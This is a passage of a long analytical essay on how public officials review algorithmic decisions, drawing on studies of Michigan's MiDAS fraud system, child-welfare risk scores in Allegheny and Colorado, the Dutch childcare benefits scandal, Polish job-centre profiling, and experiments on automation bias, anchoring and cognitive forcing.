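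In another 15 per cent of reversals, about 1,000 cases, the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 per cent, about 500 cases, the relevant information had reached the agency after the decision, but nobody had followed up. The agency could have prevented most of these reversals by phoning the claimant or checking its post again.

Lawyers noticed the problem first, through a surge of appeals in which the accusations repeatedly failed. The agency kept defending MiDAS until the federal government pressured it and claimants sued. In August 2015 it stopped letting the program decide fraud cases alone. Staff now make every fraud finding and, according to Michigan Public, contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. Before this change, many people had lost wages or homes, or gone bankrupt. Carr reports that in January 2024 a court approved a $20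 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

Michigan has since brought AI into another benefit, the food program SNAP. Daily Press reports that the state's health department now uses an AI tool to read case files and flag discrepancies before it pays benefits. The department says that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. Checking before payment is much better than accusing people afterwards. My main reservation is about incentives, because the federal error rate that Michigan wants to lower does not count wrongly rejecting an applicant as an error.

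 An official who overlooks a wrongful refusal therefore costs the state nothing on that measure.

### Scores that were wrong by accident

The best way to test whether officials can recognise a bad output is to show them some false ones, but doing so deliberately would be indefensible when a child's safety depends on the answer. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused officials to be shown false outputs.

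Allegheny County's hotline workers decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a child will enter foster care or that somebody will report the family again. If the foster-care score reached 18, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

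For well over a year, a fault put zeros into some of the calculations, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 reports. If workers had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not the score was right.

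Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that band, so the workers had evidently noticed real problems that the displayed scores missed.

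The evidence of correction was weaker for scores that were too high. Workers overrode the mandatory label in 34 per cent of all reports that carried it and 43 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They still investigated the other 57 per cent of mislabelled reports, although some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons outside the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable adjustment for exaggerated scores below the top band.

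The workers were good at noticing risk that the program had missed but much worse at noticing when it had exaggerated risk, which is the error a parent would want to contest. Their incentives may explain the difference. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) points out that overlooking a child in danger can end in a death and public outrage, so agencies have reason to investigate too much.

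De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did as well as they did because they still heard the calls and could open the underlying records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. The workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived, an advantage that may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had once worked without the scores.

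One weakness of the Allegheny study is that it mostly treats the tool's corrected score as the truth. It therefore shows that workers could detect a malfunction, but provides less evidence about whether they could tell when a properly working tool had given a family the wrong score.

### The racial gap in Allegheny County

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had let the same tool decide alone, investigating every report that scored 15 or more. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71 per cent of reported Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers' actual decisions produced a gap of 9 points.

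The county later supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, ran everything again:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
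| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The middle row describes a policy that the county never adopted and says it never would. The first row shows that workers kept the tool from more than doubling the racial gap, but the gap that remained was almost the same as before the tool existed. Workers were not aiming at equal rates. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome", and workers often disagreed with the tool about families of both races.

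A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the tool fell to 48.4 per cent and the workers rose to 50.4 per cent, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. The measure itself is also a problem, because it counts an investigation as correct if the child later enters foster care or somebody reports the family again, and the decision to investigate can itself affect both.

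### Experiments with the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides much stronger evidence on decisions of this kind. It describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see a risk score for only about half of the households, chosen at random. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

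The researchers then looked for the children in hospital records across the state. Where teams could see the score, children had 21 per cent fewer admissions involving injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations. Either result could be due to chance. If the score had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one in injuries would occur about 7 times in 100, and one at least as large as that in the index about 5 times in 100. Still, hospital records are a better measure than later reports to the agency, because they come from outside it.

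The teams achieved this by choosing different children within each level of risk, not by obeying the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without it, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. The change in their choices is clearest among children who scored 20, the maximum. Teams that saw this score and still decided not to investigate were usually right. Those children later suffered harm about 0.1 standard deviations above the average, compared with almost 0.6 when teams decided not to investigate without seeing the score.

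The trial randomised whether officials had the score, but officials made the decisions either way, so it directly shows only that a score can improve officials' decisions. To judge whether the officials improved on the program, Grimon and Mills had to estimate what the program would have done alone. They supposed that it would investigate the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, and they made assumptions that favoured it. For example, if workers investigated a child the program would have passed over, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. Officials with the score still did slightly better than the program under realistic assumptions, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

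Relying on the program alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the officials did, with no sign of preventing more harm to them. For Black children, seeing the score corrected the officials' decisions instead. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children, but teams with it investigated the two groups at similar rates. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the sample had only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

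A similar tool had different results in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, evaluated 4,752 child referrals there, and supervisors received a score for a random set of them. Supervisors responded to the scores by providing more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk. Reports of further maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

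Haim and Vaithianathan studied a western county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The morning teams investigated fewer low-risk families and more often chose a less intrusive inquiry, which benefits families who would otherwise have been investigated unnecessarily. The effects were small and faded over time. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial, so some research in this field comes from people with a stake in these tools.

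### Who gains from discretion

Evidence from employment offices gives less reason for confidence in officials. Rambjer found that Swedish caseworkers on average did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. The algorithm recommended support programmes to immigrants more often than their prospects as a group justified. Caseworkers evened this out by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers to programmes. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

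Rambjer calls the algorithm's pattern a bias in favour of immigrants, which makes sense if a place on a programme is a benefit. Caseworkers made the treatment of the two groups more equal by giving places to more Swedish-born jobseekers, but these additional participants apparently didn't benefit, and the change didn't help either group find work.

A Swiss experiment shows that officials can also use an algorithm's output for a purpose its designers did not intend. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) covers 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers in the canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each jobseeker would stay unemployed. The employment service wanted caseworkers to spot people at risk of a long spell and help them early. Each caseworker first made their own prediction, then saw the algorithm's for a random half of their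 cases.

Caseworkers changed their behaviour, but they put the extra effort into jobseekers who already had good prospects rather than the people the service had meant to help. When the algorithm predicted a short spell of unemployment, they were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month. Those jobseekers became willing to accept lower wages and left unemployment faster, although their eventual wages were no lower.

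Arni and Körtner's explanation is that caseworkers do this to avoid blame. Supervisors in Fribourg monitor results and discuss individual cases. Without a prediction, a caseworker can attribute a long spell of unemployment to a difficult case. Once the file contains a prediction that the person will find work in three months, a fourth month looks like the caseworker's failure. A preference for easy cases would not explain the pattern, because caseworkers who privately expected a short spell but saw no prediction made no extra effort. The blame theory fits the data well, but Arni and Körtner built the model to explain results they already had, and the experiment did not vary how closely supervisors watched.

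In Kentucky, judges' discretion did harm along racial lines. A 2011 law made the state one of the first to require judges to consult a risk assessment in pretrial decisions (The Intercept, 2020). The economist Alex Albright used a change in the system to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk score behind it. Adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even where the predictions stayed the same (McKay, *Who decides?*, 2025).

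Albright considers two explanations. A recommendation might change what a judge believes about the defendant, or it might change the consequences the judge faces for a mistake. Albright's results favour the second. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a lenient recommendation can cite it in their defence. The prediction in Fribourg had the opposite effect, leaving the caseworker less protected from blame.

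That cover did not help all defendants equally. Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the study, the judges' decisions with the tool were more racially unequal than either the tool's recommendations or their own earlier decisions. The pattern resembles selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's beliefs, though judges may also have responded to facts about the cases that the score left out.

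Officials' power to override algorithms narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County, compared with the tool alone, but widened one in Kentucky. This may be partly because Allegheny staff decided in front of colleagues, while a judge setting bail usually decides alone. In Allegheny, a caseworker and a supervisor both considered each report, and colleagues in neighbouring cubicles often joined in. Grimon and Mills found that the score did more for equity, on some measures, when larger teams used it, although they warn that team size was not random.

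### What the officials knew

In the successful cases, officials had specific facts that the program lacked. The Allegheny and Colorado scores both drew on a family's past and left out the new allegation. One Allegheny caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that the score would not change even if the caller said a father had killed the mother in front of the children. The researchers watched another caseworker handle a report about a family with a long record of using public services. The score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would have achieved nothing.

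Sometimes the official had the same record as the program but understood it better. When an anonymous caller repeats an old complaint about a family that the county has just investigated and cleared, the family gets a high score because the program counts the contact but not its outcome. Caseworkers also discounted some high scores because they knew that people who rely on public clinics and benefits have many records in county databases, while families with private insurance and private therapists have hardly any. Cheng and colleagues think discounting these scores helped narrow the racial gap, since Black families in the county had more contact with public services.

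Discussion notes from the Colorado trial suggest that the score helped workers use such knowledge. Teams that could see it talked somewhat more about who had custody and what had recently changed in the family. The improvement in children's health came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The score may have saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving more time for the new allegation.

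The Swedish caseworkers also had their own information, from a meeting with each jobseeker. But they could enter corrections and additions in the system, so the algorithm may already have taken account of much of what they learned. Beyond that, they often had only an overall judgement about the person's prospects, or about who deserved help. In the formula for corrected errors, s (the chance that an official has facts that contradict the output) was probably much lower in Sweden than in Colorado.

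Grimon and Mills suggest designing the system so that only the officials have some of the information. Workers who know exactly what information the program lacks have a reason to look for it and a better idea of when to trust their own judgment. In a benefits office, the obvious candidate is the claimant's own explanation, which led to about 1,000 of Michigan's reversals once somebody asked for it. The child-welfare studies don't show what a family's explanation would add, because the extra facts came from hotline callers, often teachers, doctors or police officers, and parents had no say until an investigator came to the door.

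## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

An official can have facts that contradict an output and still accept it. Suppose the file in the invented housing office contains a note of a phone call in which the woman said her partner had moved out. The official who must confirm the stop has the note open and confirms the stop anyway. This is *deference*, which means accepting an output without independently judging the case, for whatever reason.

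The cause may be psychological, if the official assumes that a program which compares thousands of records is a better guide than a phone note. It may be informational, if the screen shows "recommend stop" without mentioning the address, so the official has no reason to connect the note with the recommendation. Or it may be organisational, if the official has forty more files to close that day and must fill in a form only when disagreeing. The record is the same in each case, a click on "confirm", but a course on the dangers of trusting computers won't help an official who already knows that the output is wrong and expects trouble for saying so.

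Scholars of public administration have worried a good deal about the psychological cause. Experiments have found less of it than those worries would suggest.

### Trust in the machine

*Automation bias* is a tendency to over-rely on automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists documented it mainly in aviation and healthcare. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports that earlier researchers traced it to a belief that automated systems are inherently superior and to a reluctance to do demanding mental work. Someone with this bias may see contrary evidence and disregard it, or stop looking for evidence once the computer has given an answer.

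Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, in which people played members of a school board that had to dismiss one of three new teachers. Participants saw a written evaluation of each teacher by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance, supposedly with 95 per cent accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two kinds of evidence always conflicted. The researchers told a random half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. If people trust computers more than experts, more of them should dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when the score comes from an algorithm.

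| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two studies could be due to chance. In the third, the civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, and that gap is probably not due to chance. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal involving childcare benefits and a fraud-detection algorithm. When asked for an example of an algorithm in government, about a third of them mentioned the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was narrower (6.9 against 8.8 per cent) and could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore think the civil servants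 were reacting to the scandal rather than showing a settled distrust of algorithms.

About nine in ten participants rejected the score, whoever had produced it. This is encouraging, but the experiment made the score easy to reject. The contrary evidence was in the same small table, so participants didn't have to search for it. The experiment could therefore detect people disregarding evidence, but not people who stop looking for it. Participants also made only one decision, with no others waiting. Most of those who rejected the score dismissed the teacher whom the personnel officer had criticised, so they may have deferred to the officer.

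Experience with algorithms could also change the result. The pilots and doctors in the older studies had worked with reliable devices for years, while many of the Dutch participants barely knew that governments used algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect deference to become more common if officials get used to systems that perform well.

### Advice that suits a prejudice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits their beliefs. In their second and third studies, half of the participants read about a low-scoring teacher called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, while the rest read about one with a typical Dutch name.

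In study 2, participants of Dutch descent followed the low score in 12.3 per cent of cases when the teacher had the Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. In study 3 the pattern reversed, and the civil servants followed the low score in 5.0 per cent of cases for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3 per cent for the Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc prefer the explanation that the civil servants may have become more alert to discrimination after the scandal. The civil servants may also have wanted to look fair to a survey panel with links to the government.

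The finding from study 2 is often useful as a warning, but it is fragile. It is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one counts just the differences in the predicted direction. It is also weak evidence about algorithms. When the score came from an algorithm, the name made a difference of 1 percentage point (11.6 against 10.6 per cent), and when it came from consultants the difference was almost 7 points (12.9 against 6.2). Nearly all of the apparent prejudice came from participants who thought they were following human advice, though the sample is too small to establish that people treat the two sources differently.

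American experiments provided some of the early support for the idea. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk assessment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount that participants followed the assessment more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. The participants were not judges, so the Kentucky bail records are better evidence about professionals. The experiments also compared algorithmic advice with no advice, so they could not separate the effect of an algorithm from that of any official-looking number.

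### A weak influence on every case

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals on a larger scale. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to return. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

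About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The researchers showed the professionals what each AI gave weight to, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

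The professionals followed neither AI very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. An early summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit that ran the project, reported that human overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), emphasised that they were as likely to follow an AI whether or not its designers had made it fair.

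Both summaries are accurate, though they sound contradictory, because a slight influence can produce a large pattern if it is in the same direction every time. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this tendency disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants.

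This makes deference hard to spot from individual decisions. An employer whose staff went against the AI in almost half of such cases would probably conclude that they were thinking for themselves. In a sense they were, since Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' own preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one. The final decisions reflected these preferences as well as the AI's bias.

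Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants, who described mostly organisational and informational problems. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted to know when they should override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether a decision had turned out well. The participants worked for private firms, and officials have stronger legal duties to treat people equally, but officials may also feel bound to put their employer first.

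### Anchoring on a number

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen, even when they adjust away from it. If officials anchor on risk scores, an applicant with a high score will do worse than an otherwise identical applicant with a lower one. Testing this in a real office is awkward because it seems to require giving some people worse scores than they deserve.

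In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied admissions at a selective American university. They built two programs that predicted admission about equally well but had learned from slightly different years of data. The programs gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants, often several points apart on a ten-point scale. Chance determined which program's score the admissions officers saw, so some applicants got the more favourable of two defensible scores by luck.

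Getting the higher score by luck made little difference to admission. Among applicants on whom the programs disagreed, it raised the probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be random variation. The effect also did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened.

This is good evidence against strong anchoring, but weaker evidence against a modest amount. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, and the margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1, so the luckier score could still have raised an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues also point out that officers might have ignored the scores entirely, or might have relied on them heavily while treating a 6 and a 7 as much the same. The experiment doesn't show that officers corrected the programs' mistakes, or how they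 would have decided without a score, since every application carried one.

The timing of a program's recommendation may matter more than the recommendation itself. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this in a simulated welfare office where four language models played the reviewers. Across 16,070 decisions, the share of errors the reviewers corrected in routine cases was 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points lower, depending on the model, when they saw the recommendation before making a provisional assessment. Making the program more accurate in routine cases also led the reviewers to rely on it more in unusual ones, but only when they saw its recommendation first.

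The simulation shows that the order of steps can lead reviewers to ratify recommendations instead of using their discretion, even if their formal authority stays the same. It cannot show how large the effect would be in people. A language model may follow a recommendation in its instructions for reasons unrelated to human psychology, and the researchers represented attention and trust with separate equations, so some of the behaviour depends on how they wrote them. The paper presents its results as hypotheses to test on people. The prediction about unusual cases deserves such a test soon, because a program that is nearly always right about salaried workers may assess people with irregular earnings poorly, and its good record could discourage officials from checking.

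### A score without its grounds

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a clear case of the informational cause. From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to score applications for help with childcare costs. If an application scored high, they suspended the payments and an official reviewed the application by hand, so every flagged case nominally received human review.

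Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewing officials received a score but no details about the information behind it. Not having Dutch citizenship was one of the factors that raised the score. Because officials saw only the score, they could not tell that a family was under suspicion partly for being foreign. Had they known, they might have discounted the score or complained about the model.

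An unexplained high score gives a reviewer a reason for suspicion but no specific claim to check, such as "the declared income looks too low", so the natural response is to search the whole file for something wrong. If the benefit requires a lot of paperwork, the reviewer will often find something. A missing signature on the contract with the childcare provider was enough for the authorities to demand back everything they had paid. A reviewer who found a signature missing could easily have taken it as proof that the model was right about the family, even though a similar search might have turned up the same fault in the files of families with low scores.

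The parents were no better informed. Officials asked them for more evidence but consistently refused to say which information was false or which documents were missing, so parents had no specific accusation to answer. Even a sympathetic reviewer could not have told them why the model had selected their family.

Better explanations would not have prevented all of the harm. The tax authorities had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, so they had a reason to recover as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were true. Some of the harshest decisions were also made without any judgment. If the authorities had labelled parents as fraudsters and wanted more than €3,000 back, they automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence, and the parents lost the right to repay in instalments. The Dutch data protection authority found discrimination in the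 officials' own investigations as well as in the automated selection, according to a newspaper report that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc quote.

Amnesty International based its account on official and parliamentary documents, which show what the reviewers could see but much less of what they thought. Some reviewers may have trusted the model, shared its bias, or had doubts but nothing on the screen to support them. The wider scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents and brought down the government in January 2021.

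### What it costs to disagree

Many staff at Polish job centres thought the algorithm was bad, but early statistics suggest that counsellors overrode just under 1 in 100 profiles, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They accepted the profiles mainly because they lacked the time to consider them in detail. They also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

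Automation bias is a poor explanation for such a low override rate, because people do not usually over-trust a tool they consider useless. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics and found the same combination of criticism and reluctance to override, which they attribute to policy and to conditions in particular offices.

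The labour ministry's policy was contradictory. It presented the program as advice and left the final decision to the counsellors, but it also wanted decisions to become more standardised, and every override made them less uniform. Managers resolved this contradiction differently from place to place, so the program's output was effectively the decision in many areas and only part of a broader assessment in others.

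A simple calculation shows how incentives can silence an official who has no illusions about the computer. Let p be the official's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong. Let B be the blame for approving a wrong output, C the blame for overriding a right one, and F the extra work an override requires. An official who cares only about these costs will override when

pB > (1 − p)C + F.

Suppose nobody pays much attention to approvals, so B is 1, while a mistaken override leads to an unpleasant meeting, so C is 10. The form takes some effort, so F is 1. The official then gains nothing by overriding, even if the output is certainly wrong (p = 1). If the agency blamed both mistakes equally, with B and C at 10, the same official would override whenever p exceeded 55 per cent. Real officials also care about the people whose cases they decide, which is presumably why the Polish rate was not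 zero. But the calculation omits the citizen's loss, and an agency that questions only overrides encourages its staff to ignore that loss too.

The risk of blame can also make officials follow some recommendations more than others, as it probably did with the Kentucky judges. In some offices, staff cannot make a correction even if they are willing to take the blame. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, investigated risk scores for people who claimed help with rent or local tax, and found that council officers could raise a claimant's score but could not lower it, even if they thought it was wrong.

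### Corrections that leave no trace

The Polish counsellors may have accepted fewer of the profiles than the 99 per cent figure suggests. AlgorithmWatch reports that in some cases staff might adjust decisions to meet the jobseeker's expectations. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describe "invisible" practices by which counsellors worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

Counsellors could influence the profile through the interview's preset answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options, and someone with a bad back and no car might fit several of them. A counsellor who knew or guessed how the options affected the result could pick the one that produced the profile they wanted, then accept it without an override. Neither source reports how often this happened, so the override rate gives at best a lower limit on how often counsellors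 changed the result.

A discreet adjustment may help the jobseeker as much as an override would, and much faster than an appeal. But it depends on finding a counsellor who is willing to make it, and a counsellor can just as discreetly favour people they like. It also deprives other jobseekers of any influence. The ministry's records would show sensible answers, a matching profile and a counsellor who agreed with it, so officials judging the program by those records would conclude that it was working very well and see no reason to change the scoring for the next person with a bad back.

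### Offices where deference is rare

Deference was rare, however, among the street-level officials Snow interviewed about algorithmic tools for *From satisficing to artificing*. Most combined a tool with their own judgment, and the next most common response was to ignore it. Their approach seemed to depend on whether they understood the tool, saw value in it and could modify it, on what they thought of human judgment, and on whether the tool matched their expectations.

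Interviews probably understate deference, because professionals who defer to an algorithm may not notice that they do, and few would volunteer it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* by analysing transcripts of real meetings. In these meetings, teams in Douglas County, Colorado, decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The transcripts cover 207 reports, some of which came with a risk score from 1 to 20. The teams were supposed to discuss each report and reach an initial view before looking at any score.

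Caseworkers rarely changed their minds after seeing a score, and Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score had altered. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score conflicted with their view, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. Their criticisms were often valid, since the score took no account of the new allegation or of help the family was already getting. But some were mistaken. For example, they assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records.

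Eiermann and colleagues did not see anyone question a score that agreed with the team. "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite," one caseworker said, "you're good." The teams scrutinised scores they disagreed with, so they were well protected against errors they could recognise on their own, but poorly protected against errors they shared with the tool. If an old, unfounded complaint had raised a family's score and also made the team suspicious, the agreement would have looked like confirmation.

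Even these confident teams felt some organisational pressure. In one meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision to leave a family alone "because of the score". Both of the decisions that changed went from taking no further action to pursuing the allegation, so the few signs of deference appeared where a parent would most want officials to use their own judgement. The teams may have been more independent than usual because the tool was new and they knew that researchers were recording them.

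Judges can also be influenced by an algorithm without always following it. Lee and colleagues summarise research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on risk scores for sentencing in Virginia. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were still lenient with young defendants whom the tool rated high-risk, and they used the scores less over time.

The officials who resisted had other information to rely on or were free to ignore the algorithm. Admissions officers had essays and letters, and Colorado caseworkers had the allegation itself. The child-welfare teams in the trial by Grimon and Mills did not have to consult the score and kept full authority over their decisions. Polish counsellors had the same formal authority, but they had little time and nervous managers. These jobs are very different, and none of the studies varied the caseload or the penalty for disagreeing. Still,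 the comparisons suggest that an agency's working conditions explain more about deference than any general human tendency to trust computers.

Reviewers who use their own judgment may still correct a system poorly. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people monitoring automated recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time.

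### When following the computer is sensible

Accepting an output without much thought is reasonable if the program is usually right and the official has nothing specific to set against it. Let q again be the chance that an output is right, and let a be the chance that the official's own judgment is right. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, and that the official and the program make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the official is the one who is right is

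a(1 − q) / [a(1 − q) + q(1 − a)].

When an official and a program disagree on a yes-or-no decision, the official is more likely to be right only if the official is more accurate overall. For example, if the program is right 95 per cent of the time, the official is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the official will be right in only 17 per cent of their disagreements. Such an official would usually make the decision worse by overriding the program on a hunch, as many Swedish caseworkers seem to have done.

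A specific fact about a case can justify overriding a program that is usually right. In the housing case, the program is right 95 per cent of the time, so the odds that an output is wrong start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose the woman brings in her former partner's new lease, and that such a document is 100 times as likely to turn up if he has left as if he hasn't. The odds that the output is wrong become 100 to 19, a probability of 84 per cent, and the official should override it. Deference becomes unreasonable when an official ignores such evidence or never asks for it.

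A program's average accuracy can also hide the fact that it works badly for some people. In another made-up example, the program is right about 99 per cent of 9,000 claimants with steady earnings but only 59 per cent of 1,000 claimants with irregular earnings. Its overall accuracy is still 95 per cent. If the official's judgment is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, the official will be right in 4 per cent of disagreements about steady earners and 74 per cent of those about irregular earners. The official should therefore usually defer to the program about steady earners and overrule it about irregular earners, but cannot learn this from the overall accuracy alone.

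People who object are also unlikely to be a typical sample. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and that 10 per cent of the people with wrong outputs object but only 1 per cent of the others do. The official who handles objections will receive 50 wrong outputs and 95 right ones. The program is right in about 66 per cent of these cases, compared with 95 per cent overall, so an official whose own judgment is right 80 per cent of the time should be right in most disagreements with it. It can therefore be a serious mistake for this official to trust the program as much as a colleague who approves every output reasonably would.

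## Review procedures that make officials less likely to defer

An agency can redesign the reviewer's task so that accepting the algorithm's output takes some thought. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts most of the tested remedies for deference into two groups. Some push people to weigh the evidence themselves, and others help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Both address what the reviewer thinks and knows, but deference caused by workload or fear of blame needs different remedies, which researchers have tested much less.

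### Deciding before looking

Doctors have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap diagnoses, a technique psychologists call *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested steps of this kind on people using AI advice. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI advised them and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

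Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to get it. A comparison group had no AI. The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
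| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its advice made people less accurate. The forcing steps recovered a little under half of that loss without lowering overall accuracy, but people were still much less accurate on those meals than people with no AI. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best substitute, the drop in following wrong advice was small enough that it could be due to chance.

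The three forcing steps did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an initial answer to a 30-second wait. In an office, though, an initial answer leaves a record. The housing official would read the phone note, write "partner has moved out, keep paying", and only then see "recommend stop". Accepting the recommendation would mean visibly changing their mind. But if nobody had noted the phone call, the official would record the wrong judgment and then see the program recommend the same thing.

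*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), an American report on AI in public benefits, cites a 2024 experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues in which wrong advice did less damage when people saw it after making their own judgment. The simulated welfare office with language models as reviewers gave a similar result.

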